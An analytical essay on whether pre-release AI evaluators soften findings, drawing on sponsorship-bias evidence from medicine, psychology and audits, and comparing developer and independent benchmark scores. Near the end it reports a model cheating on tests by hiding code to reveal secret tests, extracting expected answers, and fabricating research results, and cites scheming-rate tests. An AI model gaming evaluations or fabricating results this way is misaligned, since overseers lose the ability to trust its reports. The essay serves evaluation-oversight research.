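Medicine has by far the most evidence on sponsorship. The 2017 version of Cochrane's review, by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

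Sponsored studies were 27% more likely than independent ones to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 17% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (19% to 51%). If half of the independent studies were favourable on each measure, about 64% of sponsored studies would be favourable on the first and 67% on the second.

Most of the lean was therefore already in the results. Generous wording in the conclusions seems to have added only a little, although the two estimates come from different sets of papers. Readers who checked only whether each conclusion matched its data would have missed most of the lean.

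Poor technique doesn't seem to explain it either. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between the two groups of studies in how well they randomised patients, kept track of them or reported all the planned outcomes. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment.

A company can get a favourable result by choosing what to compare its product with. Suppose an old drug helps 40% of patients at a low dose and 60% at the full dose, and a new drug helps 55%. The new drug would look 15 percentage points better in a trial against the low dose, but 5 points worse in a trial against the full dose. Both trials could be perfectly run and honestly reported, and both would pass a standard checklist, because it covers how the researchers ran the trial but not whether the comparison was fair.

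The pooled figures don't show how much of the lean in sponsors' favour comes from unfair comparisons. Companies presumably pay for trials of products they already have reason to think will work, so their trials could succeed more often even with fair comparisons.

Matching can remove some of these differences. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* looked at papers that pool the results of earlier trials. It found that 40% of those with industry support recommended the experimental drug without reservation, compared with 22% of the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The same researchers had found a significant difference (p < 0.01) in an earlier comparison that closely matched the papers by drug and disease.

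*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 trials with industry sponsors, of which 364 (89%) favoured the sponsor. That share may be high partly because the sample contains only highly cited trials, and a successful new treatment attracts more attention than a failure. Comparing trials within the sample is more informative, because all of them were highly cited. Of the trials funded only by industry, 92% favoured the sponsor, compared with 80% of those that also had other funders. But funding was not assigned at random, and companies may prefer to pay alone for their most promising drugs.

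### Psychology's shrinking effects

Psychology has one of the most lopsided counts of matched pairs in any field. For *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, repeated 100 studies from three leading journals, using the original materials where they could and asking the original authors for advice.

Of the original studies, 97% had reported a significant effect, but only 36% of the replications did. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from about 0.40 in the originals to 0.20 in the replications. The original effect was larger in 82 of the 99 pairs whose effects could be compared. If each pair were a fair coin toss, a split that uneven would happen less than once in a billion tries.

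This can happen without dishonesty. Suppose many laboratories study an effect whose true size is 0.2, each with a standard error of 0.1. Journals publish only the estimates that are significantly above zero, which here means above 0.196. About half qualify, and they average 0.28, partly because estimates that chance raised were more likely to qualify. Replications have new, independent errors, so they average 0.2. This is called regression to the mean.

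The expected split has a simple formula. If a share *s* of the original estimates passes the filter, and the replications are as precise as the originals, then

share of pairs in which the replication is smaller = 1 − s/2.

The published estimates are the top share *s* of all the estimates that laboratories could have got. On average they rank halfway down that top group, and a new estimate will fall below that rank with probability 1 − s/2. With the same standard error of 0.1, this gives:

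| True effect | Estimates that pass the filter | Average published estimate | Pairs with a smaller replication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 85% | 0.33 | 57% |
| 0.2 | 52% | 0.28 | 74% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 0.25 | 92% |

A filter that let through about a third of estimates would produce the collaboration's 83%. This is only an illustration, because the real studies covered many different effects and the replications often had larger samples than the originals. If every estimate were published, *s* would be 1 and the original estimate would be the larger one in half the pairs.

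There are possible explanations besides selection. Some of the original researchers may have tried several analyses and reported the one that worked. The replications may also have been worse. In a 2016 comment in *Science*, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues complained that some replications differed greatly from the originals. One original study had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, and its replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. Counting pairs can't rule out this explanation, because a second team that does a study badly may find a smaller effect even if the first result was right.

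### What carries over to AI testing

A model's measured capability depends on how hard the tester tries, unlike the dust readings that the Gujarat experiment relied on. A chimney emits a certain amount of dust at any given moment, so a technician who samples it for twice as long gets a more precise reading but not, on average, a higher one. Similarly, adding participants to a study in psychology or medicine makes the estimate more precise without making the effect bigger.

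The gap between a Gujarat audit and its backcheck came from bias, measurement error and changes at the plant between the two visits. In AI testing, the gap between pre-release and post-release findings also reflects differences in effort, unless someone reruns the original test with the original budget, so that both tests measure nearly the same thing.

Cutting corners also has different consequences in AI testing. An auditor who never samples the chimney must invent a reading to file a report. An AI tester who barely tries still gets a real score, usually a low one, and can report it honestly. Duflo and colleagues could call Gujarat's audits corrupt because skipping the work couldn't have produced those readings without some lying. A low pre-release score doesn't support the same accusation, because lack of effort alone could produce it.

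The clustering just below the legal limit suggests a test that should work for AI. Suppose a developer's policy requires extra safeguards for any model that completes at least half of a set of hacking tasks. Rushed testing would lower scores in general, but it would not make them cluster just below 50%. If 15 of 40 early scores fell between 40% and 50%, and only 2 fell between 50% and 60%, that would look suspicious. Later results would still be necessary, since developers might have adjusted their models to stay under the threshold, just as a factory might clean up only enough to comply. The test also requires numerical thresholds, and many judgements about AI risk are expressed in words.

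The bond study suggests looking for changes in the terms of access. If a developer gives up its right to approve one tester's reports but keeps that right over another's, a researcher could compare the two testers before and after the change. As with S&P, the researcher could also check whether any shift was largest where the tester had most to lose. But better terms often come with more time and information, so a harsher report could simply be better informed.

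An AI tester can choose a convenient comparison as easily as a drug company can. If a new model completes 45% of a set of hacking tasks, it looks alarming compared with last year's model at 20% but ordinary compared with a rival's current model at 44%. Both comparisons are accurate. METR made the second kind when it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That comparison is reasonable, since a model that adds little to what is already available may add little risk. But a researcher who compares written conclusions should record which baseline each tester used, because otherwise two testers with identical data could seem to disagree.

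In psychology, journals favoured large effects, so the original results were too large and later ones were smaller. The bias may not run in the same direction in AI testing, where selection can make early findings look too alarming if testers highlight the most alarming ones, or too reassuring if those stay private.

We can't tell from these studies how much softening to expect from AI testers. Gujarat's auditors competed to sell reports for less than an honest audit would cost, so their 29-point gap is a poor guide to what an unpaid nonprofit would do. Rating agencies are a closer match because they are few, well known and need to be believed. Duflo and colleagues think such concentrated markets give auditors better incentives, but add that recent American history suggests this isn't enough without oversight. S&P's shift of a fifth of a category was too small to see in any single bond. If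 AI testers soften their findings by a similar amount, detecting it would take many pairs.

The prospect of post-release tests may also make pre-release AI testers report more accurately, at least on results that outsiders can easily check. Duflo and colleagues found tentative evidence that audit firms reported more accurately at plants still on the old audit terms after a recent backcheck of one of their clients, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

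## What do published comparisons of AI tests show so far?

Nobody appears to have published a study that compares, across many models, the findings of testers who depend on developers for access with those of unaffiliated testers. Most writing on testers' independence is about incentives. For example, Kalkar and colleagues warn that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the independence of the evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed. Such tensions are a good reason to check whether testers soften their findings, but they don't show how often this happens.

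*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) approaches the question with a simulation. In one scenario, the evaluator becomes a company with its own budget and charges developers fees to submit models. In both runs, published scores strayed further from what they were meant to reflect, by 0.011 and 0.008. If the scenario had no effect, two runs would still change in the same direction about half the time, so their agreement is weak evidence. More runs would only show what follows from the simulation's assumptions, because no real testers took part.

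There is little data for a real study of this question. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examines technical reports on 40 open-weight language models, which anyone can download, and finds that only eight include any third-party evaluation. It also finds that 22 of the 40 took at least some of their comparison scores from other reports. When one organisation copies another's score, a database can list it under both, although only one ran the test. A researcher who counted the two entries as a pair would wrongly treat them as independent results that agree.

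The closest published evidence is only loosely relevant. Some studies compare developers' own scores with independent runs, so they are about developers rather than outside testers. Others compare two measurements by the same tester, whose relationship with the developer did not change between them.

### Developers' scores and independent runs

Epoch AI compared the scores developers reported on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, with scores from its own runs. For each developer, it used the best-performing model it had tested itself. Developers use GPQA scores to promote their models, so a high score is in the developer's favour.

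| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

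None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. The developer's score was higher for six models and lower for two, which gives a p-value of 0.29 on a sign test. The average difference was 0.7 points in the developers' favour, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to +2.0. The data are therefore consistent with no exaggeration or with an average exaggeration of a point or so, but not with an average of 5 points.

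Epoch AI's significance test for each model would miss small exaggerations. Its standard errors were mostly between 2 and 3 points, so a gap had to exceed roughly 5 points to count as significant. That threshold is probably too high, because the eight differences have a standard deviation of only 1.6 points. Both sides used the same 198 questions, which presumably cancelled out much of the noise.

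Mistral had not reported a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that the company had endorsed. Restricting the comparison to developers' own scores removes that pair, leaving six of seven differences in the developers' favour and an average difference of 1.1 points. The sign test is still not significant (p = 0.125), but the Wilcoxon signed-rank p-value falls from 0.20 to 0.03. There is a fair reason to exclude Mistral, but choosing to do so after seeing the scores makes the 0.03 hard to trust. With differences this variable, detecting a true average gap of 0.7 points with 80% power would take around 50 models.

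A small lean in the developer's favour, if one exists, need not involve dishonesty. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studies embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search and compare it. These models often take an instruction, or prompt, along with the text, and their scores change with the prompt's wording. The paper compares each published score with the scores the same model gets across a range of plausible prompts. For most of the models, the published score was above the median of that range. The paper calls this "prompt hacking" but adds that it need not be intentional, since a developer may report the score from whichever prompt worked best during development.

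A developer can produce this pattern with very little searching. If it tries three equally good prompts and reports the best result, that result will be above the median for such prompts 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³).

### Two larger gaps

Epoch AI's comparison includes only each developer's best model, so it leaves out a much larger disagreement that Epoch AI describes elsewhere. Anthropic reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI's average over 16 runs was 55%, with a margin of 3 points, so the 10-point gap is too large to attribute to chance.

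Epoch AI believes that different settings caused the gap. It couldn't say which, because organisations that publish scores often don't report the prompt or temperature they used. Epoch AI used each model's default temperature and an empty system prompt, and asked the model to reason before answering. Prompts mattered more for older models than they do for modern reasoning models, which may be why none of the eight later comparisons shows a similar gap.

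An outside evaluator's lower score can also be the wrong one. Epoch AI gives no credit for wrongly formatted answers, so Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% on a four-choice test where guessing would get 25%. The score surely understates the model's ability, but a developer who had reported 30% would have looked dishonest next to Epoch AI's result.

The best-known gap is between o3's scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI created and administers. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems, when most rival models solved about 2% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released o3 and got about 10%.

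OpenAI's figure came from a pre-release version of o3, and the number of problems in FrontierMath had changed by April. Computing may also have contributed to the drop in o3's score, as it did to the drop in its ARC-AGI scores after release. The announcement gave customers an inflated idea of the product they would get, but it may have been accurate about the model OpenAI had at the time.

According to Crouse, OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and owns its content, so Epoch AI was not an unaffiliated tester. Epoch AI still published a score well under half of OpenAI's. This is only one example, and by then anyone with access to the public model could see how well it did mathematics, but it counts against the idea that a financial tie always stops a tester from publishing unfavourable results.

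Benchmarks for agents leave more room for such gaps than a science quiz does. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure issues. A model that solved 70% of those 477 would score 66.8% on the full set if it failed the other 23 and 71.4% if it solved them all. An outsider who ran all 500 could therefore get a score several points from the developer's even if neither side did anything wrong.

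### Can these results tell us about testers?

Developers have more reason than anyone to exaggerate their GPQA scores, but they mostly didn't exaggerate them by much. One likely reason is that anyone can rerun GPQA, unlike most of the tests whose results pre-release testers publish. Exaggerating a science score also takes an active step, such as trying several prompts and keeping the best result, whereas a tester can understate a danger by not trying hard. The broad agreement on GPQA is therefore weak evidence about whether testers understate dangers.

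A far larger comparison of developers with outsiders should be possible. Lin and Lin matched 824 scores from Artificial Analysis with developers' own scores for the same models on 13 benchmarks. They wanted to know how much influence repeated measurements should have when someone combines many benchmarks into one ranking, so their analysis concerns weights and rankings and doesn't count which source scored higher. (The published analysis of Reuel and colleagues' database has the same limitation.)

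The 824 pairs aren't independent, because a single model can contribute several of them. If they were independent, a split of 54 to 46 would be significant. If they carried only as much information as 165 independent pairs, the split would have to reach about 58 to 42. Counting the split would probably take a few days. It would show how far developers' scores favour them on benchmarks that outsiders can rerun, and give researchers a baseline for judging any lean in outside testers' results.

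### METR measures the same models twice

METR's time horizons come closer to the subject, because METR tests some models before release and has since measured several of them again. In January 2026 it re-estimated 14 models with new software and a larger set of tasks. It gives both figures for these seven:

| Model | First estimate (minutes) | January 2026 (minutes) | Change | First estimate from before release? |
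| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | Yes |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | Probably not |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% | Unclear |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | No |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | No |

The last column relies partly on METR's log of updates. METR listed o3 and GPT-5 when they were released, with reports it had prepared in partnership with OpenAI. It added Claude Opus 4.5 on December 19, 2025, some weeks after the model came out. METR must have made the GPT-4 estimates after that model's release, because it hadn't yet invented the method when GPT-4 came out.

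Here a low first estimate favours the developer. Five of the seven estimates rose, which gives a p-value of 0.45. The estimates for all five models from 2025 rose (p = 0.06), but this is weak evidence, because the obvious reason to single out 2025 is that the estimates for the older models fell. The estimate for an eighth model, GPT-4o, also fell, from about 9 minutes on the old tasks and software to about 5 minutes on the new ones. Including it makes the count five rises and three falls.

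METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random noise. The set grew from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73, dropped 15 and revised 53, often because a task was confusing or easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. The old set had so few long tasks that the estimates for the strongest models were imprecise. The top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate with the old set and 2.3 times with the new one.

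METR thinks the new tasks come from a somewhat different range of difficulty. That explanation fits the changes in its estimates better than softening does. The estimates rose for strong recent models and fell for weak old ones. If METR had understated the danger of recent models before release and then corrected itself, that could account for the rises, but it would not explain why GPT-4's estimate fell by half.

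The new tasks account for the whole increase in METR's time horizon for o3. Changing only the tasks raised it from 94 minutes to 116, while changing only the software lowered it to 78.

A similar cause may explain much of GPT-5's rise. In its November 2025 pre-release report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR identified seven faulty tasks. Recalculating without them raised GPT-5's time horizon by about 28%. If the January revision fixed or removed the same tasks, a rise of about 21% would be left to explain (1.55 / 1.28 = 1.21). METR published this higher calculation two months before the re-estimate, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide that its first figure was low.

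The two models with clear pre-release estimates are also the two whose estimates rose most. If the order of the five 2025 models were random, that would happen one time in ten. But both are OpenAI models, and the other three are Anthropic's. The larger rises could reflect early testing, something about OpenAI's terms of access, or new tasks that happen to suit OpenAI's models, and five models are too few to tell which.

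### How stable is the direction?

METR's statistical correction in March 2026 showed that a 20% difference between two time horizons can come entirely from the analysis. If each January estimate dropped by the full 20% and was compared with the original first estimate, GPT-5 and o3 would still show a rise, to 171 and 97 minutes respectively, but Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would show a fall. Correcting only the later estimates could therefore turn three flattering pairs into unflattering ones.

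Other reasonable choices affect results more. The same METR analysis found that leaving out the tasks with public descriptions lowered the estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Estimates for most models changed by only 5 to 10%. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can change the estimate.

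Better results can also produce a shorter time horizon because of how METR fits a curve to them. When METR's analyst altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The real model had failed a few very easy tasks, which made the fitted curve shallow and extended it far to the right. Removing those failures made the curve steeper. A later tester who got better results from a model could therefore publish a shorter time horizon, and a sign test would count the pair in the wrong direction.

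To avoid this, a researcher could compare success rates on the tasks that both tests share and use time horizons only as a summary.

### A small table of early and later results

The table below loosely pairs results that outside organisations published on the same measure. The first result in each pair is for a version of a model that the public couldn't yet use, and the second, published later, is for either the released model or a newer checkpoint. Developers' own scores don't qualify, which rules out o3 on FrontierMath. The pairs are illustrations drawn from well-known testers' publications, not a fair sample. CAISI has no row because NIST's announcement of its 40 evaluations gave no findings.

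| Model and measure | Early result | Later result | Effort | Direction | Quality of match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3, time horizon | METR: 94 minutes | METR: 121 minutes | Early: short access, simple scaffolds. Later: more tasks, new software | Flattering | Same measure, different tasks |
| GPT-5, time horizon | METR: 138 minutes | METR: 214 minutes | Early: about three weeks. Later: more tasks, new software | Flattering | Same measure, different tasks |
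| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, time horizon | METR: 162 minutes | METR: 173 minutes | Early: two weeks. Later: not stated | Tie | Perhaps the same runs, analysed again |
| o3, ARC-AGI | ARC Prize: 76% | ARC Prize: 41% | Computing budgets differed | Flattering | Poor: different models |
| Claude Opus 4, scheming with plain prompts | Apollo: about twice the later rate | Apollo: about half the early rate | Same seven tasks | Unflattering | Same test, early snapshot against release |
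| Claude Opus 4, scheming with forceful prompts | Apollo: no significant difference | Apollo: no significant difference | Same seven tasks | Tie | Same test, early snapshot against release |
| Claude Mythos Preview, second simulated attack | AISI: never completed | AISI: completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Later: ten attempts | Flattering | Newer checkpoint, also supplied by Anthropic |

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects testing dates and durations from system cards and testers' reports. It reports that METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on July 10, 2025, and delivered preliminary results on August 1. OpenAI released the model on August 7. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the preliminary findings came ten days after the first checkpoint.

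Four pairs flatter the developer, one goes against it and two are ties. Five discordant pairs are too few for a sign test.

The count also depends on what qualifies as a tie. The later estimates for o3 and GPT-5 fall inside the intervals METR gave for the earlier ones, so a cautious coder would call them ties, leaving two flattering pairs and one unflattering pair. But METR has pointed out that its measurements share much of their uncertainty because it uses the same tasks for every model, which is a reason to count smaller differences. If only identical results counted as ties, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would join the flattering pairs and the forceful-prompt row would go against the developer, by four tasks to three. The split would then be five to two (p = 0.45).

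Looking at the pairs one by one is more useful than counting them. The rises for o3 and GPT-5 came with a new set of tasks. In the other three discordant pairs, the model had changed between the two tests. These documented changes can explain each disagreement without any softening. Softening could still have played a part, because a tester could soften a finding about a model that also changed later.

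The pre-release work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also shows that a short testing window doesn't always mean weak testing. METR gave the model up to 32 million tokens for each attempt, the most it had used, and found little benefit beyond 5 million. It also tried OpenAI's own scaffold and a simpler one with automatic summarising, but both seemed to do worse than its usual scaffold. METR's headline time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, but it reported that this would rise to 3 hours 28 minutes without the seven faulty tasks, and to 3 hours 50 minutes if cheating counted as success. The report included these two more alarming estimates even though OpenAI's staff had to approve it before publication.

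The table's main weakness is that the same organisation produced both results in every row, so no row compares a tester that depends on the developer for access with an unaffiliated one. METR still wanted access to OpenAI's next model when it re-estimated GPT-5, and Apollo needed Anthropic's permission to publish its comparison of the two versions of Opus 4. If either had softened its first finding, it would have had much the same reason to soften the second, and the two results would differ little or not at all.

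### Harsh early findings that are hard to pair

Some of the most critical pre-release findings are missing from the table because outsiders would struggle to repeat them. One is the record cheating rate METR reported for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

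R&D World reports that OpenAI acknowledges in its own system card cases in which GPT-5.6 cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. This partly confirms METR's finding and makes it hard to argue that METR exaggerated the behaviour to get attention. But a developer's account can't serve as the post-release half of a comparison, and it gives no independent estimate of how often the cheating happens.

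An unaffiliated tester remeasuring the cheating rate would need METR's tasks, about 85% of which are private. It would also need the model's unfiltered reasoning. Without that, it would probably detect less cheating, which would make the early finding look harsh. METR could repeat the test itself. It says it is free to publish the parts of its evaluation that depend only on information that is now public, so OpenAI's legal veto would not cover a repeat that used only such information.

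METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which found Anthropic's argument inadequate, is even harder to match. METR had seen non-public material from Anthropic for this review and an earlier one. An outsider could assess the published argument but not the evidence behind it, and might reach a milder or harsher conclusion just because they knew less.

Pre-release biological tests are also hard to compare with later ones. miclchen reports that SecureBio assessed two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in eight days. SecureBio keeps some of its tasks private, so a later tester would have to substitute other questions and hope they were about as difficult.

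These gaps could bias a larger table. A harsh early finding is more likely than a mild one to end up in an unflattering pair. If harsh findings depend more often on private tasks and confidential access, outsiders will be able to repeat fewer of them, and the remaining pairs will favour the developer. Suppose there are 40 discordant pairs, half with a mild early finding and half with a harsh one, and outsiders can repeat 15 of the mild findings but only 8 of the harsh ones. Then 15 of the 23 published pairs, or 65%, would flatter the developer even if every tester was honest.
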